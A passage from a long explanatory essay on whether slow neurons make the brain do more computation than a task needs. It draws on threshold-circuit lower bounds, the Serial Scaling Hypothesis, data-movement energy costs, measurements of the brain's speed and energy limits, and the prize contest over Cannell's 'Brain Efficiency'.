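| In order | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| Pairs, then filling the gaps | 2,036 | 19 |
| Doubling the distance each round | 9,217 | 10 |

No method can use fewer than 1,023 additions, because each new total needs at least one. A limit of ten steps therefore multiplies the work by at most nine, and a limit of nineteen steps multiplies it by at most two. Cannell likewise said that parallel algorithms tend to use only marginally more computation. If thinking consists mostly of tasks like this one, the slowness of neurons explains very little of the brain's workload.

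### Parity

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. An exclusive-or gate does this for two bits, and 29 such gates do it for 30 bits. The gates form five layers when arranged as a tree.

Now suppose the circuit has only two layers, with AND gates in the first and a single OR gate in the second. Each AND gate checks some of the bits for particular values and outputs 1 if they all match. If a gate left one bit unchecked, changing that bit would change the parity but not the gate's output, so the circuit would sometimes be wrong. Each gate must therefore check all 30 bits, which means it outputs 1 for exactly one string. The circuit needs a separate AND gate for each of the 2²⁹ strings with an odd number of ones, or about 537 million gates.

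The number of gates drops steeply with two more layers. The circuit can divide the bits into five groups of six, compute the parity of each group with 32 AND gates and an OR gate, and then compute the parity of the five results with 16 AND gates and an OR gate. This takes 182 gates, not counting those that only invert a signal. But Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that for any fixed number of layers, the number of AND and OR gates needed for parity still grows exponentially with some power of the number of bits.

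But neurons are more capable than AND and OR gates. Theorists often model a neuron as a threshold gate, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a set level. *Size, Depth and Energy of Threshold Circuits Computing Parity Function* (Uchizawa, 2020) gives a formula by which 31 threshold gates in two layers are enough to determine whether a 30-bit string has an odd number of 1s. In the first layer, one gate outputs 1 if the string has at least one 1, another if it has at least two, and so on up to 30. The last gate adds the outputs of the odd-numbered gates and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones, which leaves 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. By the same formula, 13 gates are enough with three layers.

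The circuit therefore needed 537 million gates because it used AND and OR, and the example gives no reason to think that a shallow network of neurons would have to be large. No one knows whether any ordinary task would force such a network to be enormous. Uchizawa points out that theorists cannot even rule out that two layers of threshold gates, in numbers that grow only moderately with the input, can solve every problem in a class called EXP^NP. Some problems in that class provably take exponential time on an ordinary computer. Few people believe that two layers could do this, but a proof that slow neurons must do extra work would have to settle questions of this kind.

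### Limits on how many neurons fire

Neurons are also limited by energy, which these circuits don't account for. A single spike uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the fuel of cells, while a silent neuron uses much less. Uchizawa, Douglas and Maass (2006), in *Energy Complexity and Entropy of Threshold Circuits*, note that about half the gates in a typical threshold circuit output 1 during a computation, whereas only about one per cent of the brain's neurons fire. In the two-layer parity circuit, for example, half of the counting gates fire on average, because a random string of 30 bits has an average of 15 ones.

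They define the energy complexity of a circuit as the number of gates that output 1, either on average or for the worst input. They then show how to rebuild many circuits so that few gates fire. The new circuit computes the original gates' outputs one at a time, and each output determines which one it computes next. They arrange these steps so that a gate fires only when the computation takes the less demanding branch. If the original circuit has 1,024 possible firing patterns, the new one has at most 1,024 gates, of which no more than 11 fire. Their method keeps circuits reasonably small for parity, for comparing two numbers and for routing a signal to an address. At the time they knew of no task that small threshold circuits could perform only with very many firing patterns.

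The new circuit uses less energy but may be deeper, with as many layers as the old one had gates, plus one. For example, in a circuit for parity, a chain of five gates checks in turn whether the string has at least 30, 24, 18, 12 or 6 ones, and the first gate to fire stops the later ones from firing. Five more gates do the same for the remainder, from 5 down to 1. A last gate fires if the remainder is odd. At most three of these eleven gates fire for any string, but the gates have to work one after another.

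| Parity of 30 bits with threshold gates | Gates | Layers | Most that fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting gates, side by side | 31 | 2 | 30 |
| Two chains of checks | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| One gate for each even string | 2²⁹ + 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the largest of these circuits, each first-layer gate recognises one even string, and the output gate fires only if none of those gates fires. Uchizawa cites a proof that if only one gate may fire, the circuit needs at least 2²⁹ gates, whatever its depth. If a few more gates may fire, depth and energy can substitute for each other, but a circuit with little of either may have to be very large.

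Uchizawa and Eiji Takimoto proved this for a related task in *Exponential lower bounds on the size of constant-depth threshold circuits* (2008). Given two strings of n bits, the circuit must decide whether the number of places where both have a 1 is odd. A small circuit with a few layers can do this if many gates may fire. If the number of layers is fixed and the number of firing gates grows more slowly than any power of n, the circuit needs exponentially many gates. According to *New Bounds for Energy Complexity of Boolean Functions* (2018), proving such an exponential bound without the limit on firing is an important open question.

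A later result allows calculations with actual numbers. Uchizawa and Abe (2021), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Threshold Circuits of Sub-Linear Depth and Energy*, consider a simpler comparison, which theorists have used as a model of pattern matching in the brain: do two strings of n bits have a 1 in the same place anywhere? Suppose a threshold circuit for this task has s gates in d layers, at most e of them fire, and its weights are whole numbers no larger than w. They prove that

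n ≤ e × d × (log s + log w + log n),

with logarithms to base 2. Take two strings of 1,000 bits. Without a limit on firing, 1,001 gates in two layers are enough, one for each place and one to combine them. If no more than 11 gates may fire and the weights go up to 10,000, a two-layer circuit needs at least 4.8 million gates. With 101 layers, Uchizawa and Abe's construction needs only about 2,000 gates, and still no more than 11 fire.

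In this example, two limits that real neurons have combine to force a circuit to be thousands of times larger, and the proof covers every threshold circuit. It is the nearest thing to a proof of the objection's second and third premises. But the formula contains the product of e and d, which is huge for a whole brain. If one per cent of 100 billion neurons can fire at once, e is a billion. With d at ten, the inequality then holds for any n up to ten billion, however few gates the circuit has. The eyes send their signals to the brain along only about two million nerve fibres, far below that limit. If the combined limits force extra neurons, they must do so in small local circuits where only a handful of cells can fire.

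Even there, extra neurons are not quite the same as extra work. Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate counts the spikes that cross synapses, so a silent neuron adds only to his separate allowance for determining whether each neuron fires. A brain that saved energy by using many mostly silent neurons would be larger than necessary but could be doing less work, as measured by spikes.

### Problems that may need long chains

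Parity and running totals both have short methods. To find tasks that don't, theorists sort problems by how fast the circuits needed to solve them grow with the length of the input, n. They usually call a circuit practical if its number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. TC⁰ is the class of problems that practical threshold circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. It includes addition, multiplication, division and sorting. TC is defined the same way but allows the number of layers to grow like a fixed power of log n. For a million bits, log n is about 20 and its square is about 400.

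Tracking a ball hidden under one of five shuffled cups is a problem that probably falls between TC⁰ and the harder problems. If the cups are swapped a thousand times, one player can follow the ball one swap at a time. A team of players can instead combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. Theorists suspect, but have not proved, that no practical threshold circuit with a fixed number of layers can track the ball through arbitrarily long sequences of swaps.

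A problem in TC can be solved in few serial steps, but doing so may take much more total work, because "a fixed power of n" covers n³ as well as n. For example, suppose a town has 1,000 junctions, each with three one-way streets leading out, and we want to know whether a driver can get from one junction to another. Searching outwards from the start and following each street once takes about 3,000 operations, but it may also take nearly 1,000 rounds if the streets form a long winding chain. The standard method with few steps makes a table of which junctions are one street apart, combines the table with itself to find those up to two streets apart, and repeats this to reach four, eight and so on. Ten repetitions cover every possible route. Gates that accept many inputs can complete each repetition in two layers, so the whole calculation takes only twenty layers. But each repetition checks every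 possible halfway point for every pair of junctions, which is a billion checks. The total of ten billion is about three million times the work of the plain search.

This is closer than parity to what the objection needs, because planning involves finding a path through many possible states. But nobody has proved that the extra work is unavoidable, and later methods offer better tradeoffs between steps and work. The extra work is also large only when routes are long. If every junction is within ten streets of the start, a search that explores in all directions at once takes ten rounds and follows at most 3,000 streets.

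For some problems in P, theorists know of no short method of practical size. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to work out the final output of a circuit of logic gates, given its diagram and input. The obvious method is to evaluate the gates in order. A simple procedure that is easy to run in parallel can translate any problem in P into this one, so the circuit value problem is P-complete. A short method for it would therefore provide short methods for everything in P. Most theorists think this is impossible and expect P-complete problems to be inherently serial, which would make P larger than TC, but they haven't proved even that P is larger than TC⁰.

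### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) apply these ideas to machine learning. They argue that progress on many important problems requires more serial computation, and that adding parallel computation alone is not enough. In their Sudoku example, a person can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, while each blank in a hard puzzle depends on others. Solving many easy puzzles may take the same total work as solving one hard one, but extra helpers speed up only the easy ones.

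They propose that four kinds of problem are inherently serial, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

- Cellular automata are rows of cells that change by a fixed rule. In one called Rule 110, each cell is on or off, and its next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours, which gives eight cases. The rule is still rich enough to carry out any computation. Predicting a cell many rows ahead is P-complete, so there is no general shortcut if the common belief about P is right.
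- The mechanics of many moving bodies can also carry out any computation, since perfectly elastic billiard balls can act as logic gates. Predicting where they will be therefore has the same difficulty. Liu and colleagues extend this to video, where a program that loses track of a hidden object has to work through everything that has happened to it since.
- For decisions made in sequence, they construct particular problems and prove that even a nearly optimal choice of action is inherently serial.
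- For mathematical questions, they argue by resemblance. Solving a school word problem means working through quantities that depend on one another, much like the arithmetic version of the circuit value problem.

They then classify types of artificial network by whether a machine can run them in parallel and whether they can solve inherently serial problems.

| Type of model | Runs in parallel | Can solve inherently serial problems |
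|---|---|---|
| Plain layered network, one pass | Yes | No |
| Transformer, one pass | Yes | No |
| State-space model such as Mamba, one pass | Yes | No |
| Recurrent network | No | Yes |
| Network that repeats its layers | No | Yes |
| Chain of thought | No | Yes |
| Diffusion model built on a TC⁰ network | Not so far | No |

Most language models use a design called the transformer. A transformer with 96 layers performs 96 layers of computation in one forward pass, whether its input is ten words or ten thousand. A recurrent network with 96 layers passes an internal state from each word to the next, so n words take 96n steps. A transformer can also take more steps by writing a chain of thought, the intermediate text before an answer, because each new token (a word or part of a word) requires another pass. At 96 layers per pass, writing 32,768 tokens takes more than three million steps in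 sequence. Given enough such text, a transformer can in principle solve any problem in P.

Diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise over many rounds, look serial too. Liu and colleagues prove that if the underlying network is in TC⁰, even infinitely many rounds add at most a fixed amount of useful depth. The proof assumes a well-trained network and an output whose complexity does not grow with the problem.

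All the "no" entries depend on the unproved belief that inherently serial problems exist. Liu and colleagues also say that their arguments concern the worst case. A parallel method may solve most of the instances that occur in practice, or give a good enough approximation. Both exceptions matter for intelligence. A goalkeeper can stop a ball without calculating the path of every air molecule around it, and a chess player can pick a good move without proving that it is the best. For problems harder than those in P, the amount of computation is a bigger obstacle than depth. Liu and colleagues also call for more experiments on how serial real tasks are.

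If the hypothesis is right, it affects brains differently from a single pass through a transformer. The brain is full of loops, like a recurrent network, so a person who needs more steps can take more time. At Cannell's figure of about ten milliseconds a step, an hour allows about 360,000 steps. A person working through a long calculation does the same steps as a serial machine, and doing them more slowly does not itself add work. The brain does extra work only when it has to answer quickly and replaces a long chain of steps with a wide, shallow computation.

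Some chains are too long for a person to finish. Eighty years at that rate allows about 2.5 × 10¹¹ steps, and a processor that performs a billion operations a second finishes a chain of that length in just over four minutes. The Serial Scaling Hypothesis therefore gives more support to the claim that machines could do things brains cannot than to the claim that they could match brains with less work. The third premise of the objection allows for either, but only the second would lower an estimate of the computation needed to equal a person.

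### The cost of moving data

Cannell does not dispute that serial algorithms can need fewer operations. He replies that operation counts leave out the energy of moving data, which grows with wire length. Because chips have to stay cool, engineers build them flat. A memory with M cells therefore covers an area proportional to M, and the distance to a typical cell grows like √M. When the memory is a hundred times larger, each fetch uses about ten times as much energy.

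*Brain Efficiency* applies this to a graphics chip running a brain-sized network. For every step of the network, the chip would have to read about 10¹⁵ bits of connection strengths from memory 3 centimetres away. At Cannell's figure of 10⁻¹⁹ joules to move one bit one nanometre, each step would take about 3,000 joules, so a hundred steps a second would draw 300 kilowatts. The brain keeps these strengths in its synapses and sends only the neurons' signals over long distances, and those signals are about 10,000 times fewer.

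The essay also compares three designs for a machine ten centimetres square. A purely serial computer performs one instruction at a time, and only a few billion a second if it often has to fetch data from random places. A parallel computer could do 10¹⁶ times as much in the best case, though it too slows down when data are far away. A neuromorphic computer, which like the brain stores and processes data in the same parts, keeps its full speed even in the worst case. Cannell concludes that the physical advantages of parallel machines far outweigh the small savings in operations that serial algorithms offer.

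The factor of 10¹⁶ is roughly the number of nanometre-sized parts that fit in the square, and it assumes they all operate at once. At one electronvolt per operation, Cannell's figure for reliable switching, 10¹⁶ parts working a billion times a second would give off 1.6 megawatts, which would destroy the machine. But his argument still holds, because ten watts would power about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second at that energy, some ten billion times as many as the serial machine performs. Replacing the whole brain with one fast serial processor would therefore require an algorithm that reduces the work by at least that factor.

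The argument is weaker against long chains that use little memory. The formula for the sine takes twelve steps, but its constants can sit beside the arithmetic unit. The shallow alternative needs 17 gigabytes of memory, most of it far from the unit. Accounting for data movement therefore favours the serial method in this case.

The same is true of running totals. With 1,024 adders in a row, one for each number, the serial method passes each total to the next adder, so values travel 1,023 places altogether. In the ten-step method, values travel one place in the first round but 512 in the last, for a total of 698,027 places. The ten-step method performs nine times as many additions and needs almost 700 times as much wiring distance. A computation can therefore be serial without using distant memory, even when a parallel method for the same task uses a lot of wire.

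Route planning suits Cannell's argument better, because the plain search jumps around a stored map. How much these jumps matter depends on how much work the serial method saves. If fetching each street took a thousand times as much energy as one of the table method's checks, the search would use the energy of three million checks, while the table method would still perform ten billion. When a serial method saves only a factor of two, as with running totals, a few distant fetches would cancel the saving.

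### A small serial processor beside a large parallel one

In reply, the commenter proposed adding a small, fast serial processor to a large parallel one. He suggested that the brain, which has no such processor, may need workarounds for any parts of thinking that would benefit from long chains of steps, and that these workarounds could waste resources or limit what the brain can do. He did not claim to know that such parts exist.

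Under the square-root rule, a small processor uses much less energy to move data than a brain-sized one. A one-megabyte memory holds about 8 million bits. The brain-sized network in Cannell's example needs 10¹⁵ bits, about 120 million times as many. If both memories are flat and equally dense, a fetch from the small one travels about 1/11,000 as far as a fetch from the large one. A chain of steps that can work within a megabyte therefore uses little energy, even if it is very long.

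The gain in time can be large even if only a tiny part of the work is serial. Suppose a task takes 10¹² operations, and a million of them must happen one after another. At a hundred steps a second, those million steps take nearly three hours, and adding neurons would not shorten that time. A processor running at a billion steps a second finishes them in a millisecond. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a task that cannot run in parallel limits the total speed-up.

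Such a processor would reduce the total work only if the brain uses a wasteful method in place of the long chain of steps. If a person can wait three hours for the brain to finish the chain, the machine does the same work faster. But if the brain has to answer within a second, it must use a shallow method or settle for a worse answer, and the serial processor could then save work or improve the result.

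Cannell's objections are reasons to limit the size of the serial part. He noted that ordinary processors and graphics chips both use tens of billions of transistors. Ordinary processors use them to run a few dozen cores, while graphics chips run tens of thousands of arithmetic units at clock rates that are not much lower. Making a serial processor bigger therefore does little to make it faster. The serial and parallel parts also have to exchange data, so they work best together when the serial part receives a small problem, takes many steps, and returns a short answer. Liu and colleagues likewise recommend hardware that has fast sequential processing and moves less data, and they treat these aims as compatible.

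People already use this arrangement whenever they use a computer. The commenter found his laptop's serial speed useful and wondered whether it would also help inside the brain's own algorithms, where it could contribute to every act of perception or planning. A laptop helps only with problems that its user can put into words or code, and exchanging data through eyes and fingers takes seconds. Nobody has shown which steps of seeing, speaking or planning would benefit from a closer connection, or how much of the brain's work fast serial computation would replace.

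## Measurements of the brain's limits and of how close it comes to optimal

Theorists choose the limits on their circuits, but researchers can measure the limits on real brains: how many steps the brain has time for, how many neurons it has the energy to fire, how much wiring connects them, and how fast a person can write down a result or act on it. Evolution could not have used an algorithm that exceeds any of these limits, however little work it needs.

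### How many steps fit into a glance

In 1982, the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard calculated that the brain must carry out a complex act in fewer than about a hundred sequential steps, because a neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs and people perform such acts in a few hundred milliseconds. AI programs of the time took millions of steps. Feldman and Ballard used this 100-step argument to support models in which very many simple units work at once.

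In 1996, Simon Thorpe and colleagues showed people photographs they had never seen, each for 20 milliseconds, and asked whether each one contained an animal. People answered correctly about 94 per cent of the time. Electrodes on the scalp picked up a difference in brain activity between photographs with and without animals about 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared. *Brain Efficiency* allows about ten milliseconds for a group of neurons to collect a few spikes and pass on a result, so 150 milliseconds is enough time for about fifteen steps, some of which happen in the eye.

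The brain takes longer to process some images than others. In 2019 Kohitij Kar and colleagues collected hundreds of images that people and monkeys recognise well but that artificial networks without loops often get wrong. They recorded from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system where neural activity reveals which object the animal is looking at. For the difficult images, this information appeared about 30 milliseconds later than for other images that the monkeys recognised equally well. Kar and colleagues concluded that the brain was sending signals around its loops for further processing. Artificial networks with very many layers, and shallower ones with loops, predicted the late activity better than ordinary networks did.

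| Activity | Time | Steps of 10 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Extra processing for a difficult image | 30 ms | 3 |
| Telling animal photographs from others | 150 ms | 15 |
| Responding by hand in the animal test | about 445 ms | about 45 |
| Thinking for eight hours | 28,800 s | 2.9 million |

These conversions are rough. The fastest neurons fire about a thousand times a second, so some steps may take much less than ten milliseconds. A neuron also does more than one elementary operation per step, because it combines thousands of inputs at once. A computer that adds numbers in pairs needs fourteen rounds to sum 10,000 of them, so fifteen neural steps could correspond to about 200 rounds of addition.

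Even so, the limit excludes some methods that computers use. ResNet-152, the image classifier in Carlsmith's report, has 152 layers and would need about a second and a half at ten milliseconds a layer. The thousand-step method that the commenter imagined would need ten seconds for every picture, which is too slow for an animal that has to notice predators in time to escape.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, described a likely consequence in *Cached Thoughts* (2007). A programmer who had to produce quick answers with a hundred billion processors, each running at only 100 steps a second, would store as many answers as possible in advance and look them up. The table of sines uses the same method. Yudkowsky suggested that the brain does this a great deal. The timing studies show that vision uses few steps, but they don't show how much of the brain works by looking up stored answers,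 or whether a method with more steps would need less work.

### Hours of thought, with and without paper

People can also think for hours, which seems to remove the limit. Eight hours at a hundred steps a second allows 2.9 million steps, enough for many chains that are too long to complete in a glance.

But a deliberate step takes far longer than a neural one. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by the school method takes a hundred single-digit products, plus the additions. At one operation per second, each takes as long as a hundred neural steps, and a person could perform at most 28,800 in an eight-hour day. Most people would also lose track of the intermediate results long before the end.

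Deliberation is also built out of fast operations. A chess player who spends twenty minutes on a move still takes in each imagined position in a moment, with circuits that have time for only a few dozen steps. If those circuits do extra work because they have to be shallow, the player repeats that extra work at every position. More thinking time lets people follow a serial procedure on top of the brain's basic operations, but it doesn't change how those operations work. The commenter on Cannell's essay was interested in the basic operations.

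Writing things down on paper solves the problem of forgetting, but writing and reading take time. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology, estimates that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits of information a second. A fast typist, for example, types about ten characters a second, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. Other skilled activities, such as memory contests and video games, give similar rates. By contrast, the light-sensitive cells of the eye take in around a billion bits a second.

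A person writing at 10 bits a second needs more than three seconds, or about 320 neural steps, to write down an arbitrary 32-bit number, and has to read it back later. Copying out the contents of a one-megabyte memory would take more than nine days of writing nonstop. So a person with a notebook can run an algorithm that constantly stores and fetches intermediate results, but it would be too slow to be practical. A person with a computer can hand over the whole chain of steps, but then the computer runs the algorithm instead of the brain.

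Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected that Zheng and Meister leave out the signals people use without thinking when they stand, walk or recover from a stumble. Including them would give a much higher rate. The objection matters if the figure of 10 bits a second is meant to describe everything the nervous system does, but it matters less for notes on paper, which depend on deliberate acts.

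The figure is also a poor guide to how much computation the brain needs, because an answer can be short and still be hard to find. A chess move chosen from about thirty legal ones carries at most five bits, whether a beginner picks it at random or a powerful program searches for hours. Combined with Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the figure implies that the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations for each bit of behaviour, but that ratio does not by itself show that the brain is wasteful.

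### Few neurons can fire at once

Each spike a neuron fires uses more than two billion molecules of ATP, which limits how many spikes the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, can produce. Peter Lennie calculated this limit in 2003. After keeping its cells alive and ready to fire, the cortex has about 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules of ATP a minute left for spikes, or 13 per cent of its total. Shared among 19 billion neurons, that allows each neuron an average of about one spike every six seconds. Neurons that are responding strongly fire much faster than that, so most of the others have to stay almost silent. Lennie concluded that perhaps fewer than one per cent of neurons can be substantially active at the same time.

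This limit prevents the brain from using any method that keeps most of the network busy at every step. If every cortical neuron fired a hundred times a second, the cortex would need more than eighty times as much energy as it uses now. A graphics chip can use such methods. Cannell estimates that about half its transistors switch in each clock cycle.

The brain can't raise its energy use much for a difficult problem, either. Sharna Jamadar's laboratory reviewed measurements of glucose consumption and blood flow and found that the brain uses only about 5 per cent more energy during active tasks than at rest (*How Much Energy Does It Take to Think*, Quanta Magazine, 2025). Both are indirect measures of energy use, although glucose supplies the vast majority of the brain's ATP. For a brain that runs on 20 watts, the increase is about one watt.

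A single task may need more than a twentieth of the brain's work, because some of the activity at rest keeps the brain ready to see, remember and plan, and the task may depend on it. But the small difference between the brain at rest and the brain on a task makes it doubtful that a whole-brain estimate measures the work any one task requires. Carlsmith's programmer uses her whole brain for an hour, including the parts that control her breathing and detect that someone has come into the room.

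A shortage of energy has also affected how individual synapses work. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes an experiment on the synapse that carries signals from the retina to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. A spike there produces a current in the receiving cell. Larger currents would transmit more information but use more energy, and natural currents are close to the size that transmits the most information per unit of energy. This size is optimal only because energy is scarce, and the synapse could transmit more information if energy were plentiful.

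### The cost of wiring

Most of the energy the cortex uses to handle information goes to moving it. Levy and Calvert (2021) give the ratio in their title, *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*. According to their preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, the brain receives 20 watts of glucose, of which about 0.1 watts of ATP go to computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts to long-distance communication. These figures depend on what counts as computation. Levy and Calvert used their own definition and had to divide up the energy differently from earlier researchers.

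Brains reduce wiring by keeping most connections short. *Making BREAD*, a review of what AI designers could learn from biology, says that nearby neurons are densely connected and distant ones rarely are, but a signal can still get from any neuron to any other in a few jumps. Even so, the white matter that contains the long connections makes up about half the human brain. A cortical neuron with 10,000 synapses can receive signals from at most one in two million of the others. Connecting every cortical neuron to every other would therefore take about two million times as many synapses as the brain has, or about 4 × 10²⁰.

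That rules out methods in which any part of the network can read any other part directly. A computer's processor can read any address in memory, so it is easy to program one to plan a route by jumping around a stored map. Neurons would have to do this through a chain of relays or by some quite different method.

Computers also use much more energy to move data than to compute with it. According to figures in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers on a chip can take about 20 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule), while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, about 64,000 times as much. The objection's first premise, that computers do not share the brain's limits, or not to the same degree, is strongest for speed, where the gap is enormous, and weakest for wiring. Engineers can accept the energy use of a distant fetch when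 an algorithm needs one, but if they replace the brain's methods with ones that fetch data constantly, the energy used to move the data will cancel out much of the saving.

### Griffiths on three human limits

Tom Griffiths, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, uses limits like these to explain the character of human intelligence. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), he notes that people have only one lifetime in which to learn, only one brain to compute with, and only slow channels such as speech for passing on what they know. He argues that a short life favours learning quickly from few examples, and that a single brain's limited computation favours dividing problems into parts and choosing carefully what to think about. Language, teaching and culture are valuable, in his account, because communication is slow and no one can copy a skill directly from another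 person.

On this account, the limits determine which problems people face as well as how they solve them. A company can give a machine the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes of text, add processors to it, and copy everything it has learned in minutes. Such a machine may not need some of the abilities that people rely on, so it may be able to skip the work they take. Griffiths doesn't estimate how much of the brain's work that would be, and the machine could instead have to do more work than the brain. People may do more computation on each piece of experience because they learn from so little, but a machine that learns from far more experience has more pieces to process.

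### Cannell's case that the brain is near-optimal

Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* instead argues from the limits that the brain could hardly be better designed, given a ten-watt energy supply. It covers energy, size, speed and circuits in turn.

Cannell calculates how much energy the brain's wires and synapses would use in a machine made of the best parts that ordinary physics allows. He treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that moving a bit from one tile to the next takes a minimum amount of energy. Landauer's principle puts the minimum for erasing a bit at about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt.) But a switch that uses so little energy makes errors almost half the time, so Cannell allows up to one electronvolt for reliable signals. If the brain's wiring carries 10 bits a second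 over a total of about a million kilometres, the length his figures imply, the wires need about one watt.

Cannell counts each event at a synapse as one multiplication with a precision of up to 8 bits. The synapse multiplies by letting charged particles through a membrane, and it needs about 100,000 of them to keep random variation from making the result imprecise. The brain has some 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each active about once every two seconds, so it performs around 10¹⁴ multiplications a second, or several times more if each event involves several operations. He estimates that this takes between 0.1 and 1 watt. Wires and synapses together need perhaps 2 watts, so a brain that uses 10 watts is within about a factor of ten of the limit.

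The same approach explains why the brain is slow. Nerve signals travel at up to 100 metres a second and neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, both around a million times slower than in a computer. Cannell estimates that circuits at the brain's low voltages could switch a thousand times faster than neurons, but power use rises in proportion to speed. A brain-like machine that uses 10 watts at a thousand steps a second would use 10 kilowatts at a million and 10 megawatts at a billion. At 10 megawatts, anything the size of a head would become hotter than the surface of the sun.

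An animal with ten watts of power must therefore choose between a large slow memory and a small fast one. Cannell thinks the large memory is the better choice because a learner has to store its experience. He estimates that people take in about a million bits a second through their senses, after compression, for a billion seconds, or 10¹⁵ bits in total. The brain's synapses can also store about 10¹⁵ bits, at five bits each, and Cannell writes that the match is probably not a coincidence. But people forget nearly everything they see, so it is unclear why they would need room for a complete recording. At Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits a second for behaviour, a person would produce only 10¹⁰ bits in the same lifetime.

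Cannell finds the brain perhaps ten to a hundred times wider than the smallest possible machine of equal power, but argues that a smaller one would be hard to cool. He supports this by calculating how hot the brain would become if it lost heat only by radiation. Several readers pointed out that brains and chips don't cool themselves that way. One calculated that water flowing fast through pipes with a total cross-section of 10 cm by 10 cm could carry away 400 megawatts. Cannell replied that his radiation calculation only gives an idea of how much heat leaves each square centimetre, and accepted that blood and sweat relax the limit somewhat.

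He admits that circuits are harder to assess. Because people recognise complex scenes in a dozen to a hundred steps, he concludes that the brain's circuits are close to the minimum depth. He also points to a known design for multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix, which he thinks is much of what the brain does. In this design, input wires cross output wires, and a small device at each crossing holds one entry of the matrix. All the devices work at once, and no stored number has to move. The cerebellum, which is at the back of the brain and helps control movement, resembles a three-dimensional version of this design.

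### The prize contest

The essay attracted little technical criticism at first. In April 2023 Gietelink Oldenziel posted *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, which asked readers to check the essay's physics. He said he could not assess the analysis himself and would reward entries that advanced the debate, whoever turned out to be right. More than a hundred comments followed. Steven Byrnes, Ege Erdil, and the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil and spxtr won $150 each, and Cannell paid part of the prize money.

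DaemonicSigil (2023) disputed the minimum energies in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. Representing a bit reliably may take one electronvolt, but a machine can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, and has to lose only about 0.02 electronvolts. Cannell calculated that multiplying with clouds of charged particles takes about 6,000 electronvolts each time, but physics doesn't require a machine to multiply that way. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers needs at most 0.32 electronvolts, so 10¹⁴ multiplications a second would take five microwatts. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

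Cannell answered that he was talking about conventional computers, which lose the energy of each bit. Machines that recover it are called reversible, and he considers them about as exotic as quantum computers. He agreed that he should have said "limits for conventional computation" every time. Gietelink Oldenziel thought at this stage that Cannell had the stronger argument, because the essay had clearly excluded exotic machines.

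Byrnes and others then disputed the conventional case. Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, explains that a transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a signal in a wire would stand out from the noise at about 0.7 millivolts. Chips use the transistor's voltage for both because that is simpler. The energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so a wire at 0.7 millivolts would lose roughly a million times less. To run wires at that voltage, engineers would need either tiny devices to raise it at the end of each wire or a new kind of switch. Byrnes thinks this is very hard on a commercial chip but breaks no law of physics.

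The contestant spxtr tested Cannell's rule on a real product, following a suggestion by Erdil. A certain coaxial cable 100 metres long loses 906 of every 1,000 milliwatts sent through it at 5 gigahertz. By a standard formula, it can carry about 160 billion bits a second, so it loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Cannell had given 10 as the lowest possible figure. He replied that a much thicker wire can always save energy but takes up more space. That is a fair point about brains and chips, where space is short, but it makes his limit a trade-off between size and energy rather than a law about wires. Cannell later regretted calling it "fundamental".

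One commenter also traced the tile model to a series of papers by Ralph Cavin, Victor Zhirnov and others about the most densely packed processors possible. The energy per tile in these papers is a simplification for very short connections that copy one output to several neighbouring switches. For longer wires, the papers use the same formula as Byrnes.

Cannell's best reply is that thin nerve fibres and copper wires on chips use roughly similar amounts of energy to carry a bit one nanometre, although evolution and engineers started from quite different materials. He takes this as a sign that both have reached a real limit. Byrnes thinks a formula built from the same few physical constants was likely to come out near the right answer anyway.

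In another exchange, a commenter couldn't see how a brain could be near any thermodynamic limit when it releases some 10,000 molecules to pass one spike across a synapse, then pumps them back along with thousands of ions. Cannell replied that a synapse does much more than pass on one bit, because it also reads a stored strength, multiplies by it and adjusts it. The commenter answered that this still did not explain why the job takes 10,000 molecules, and they did not settle the matter.

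In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that he had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view but was now "much more skeptical". He thought the tile model was probably invalid, but still found much of what Cannell wrote about design trade-offs sensible and important.

### Cheap operations and unnecessary ones

The contest was mainly about the energy used per operation. A machine's total energy use is that amount multiplied by the number of operations, and the fixed-workload assumption concerns only the number. Even if Cannell is right about every wire and synapse, and the brain does each operation with about as little energy as possible, it could still be doing a thousand times more operations than the task needs. A participant in the discussion of DaemonicSigil's post pointed out that rewriting a program can save work, and that the amount saved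 has nothing to do with the physics of the hardware.

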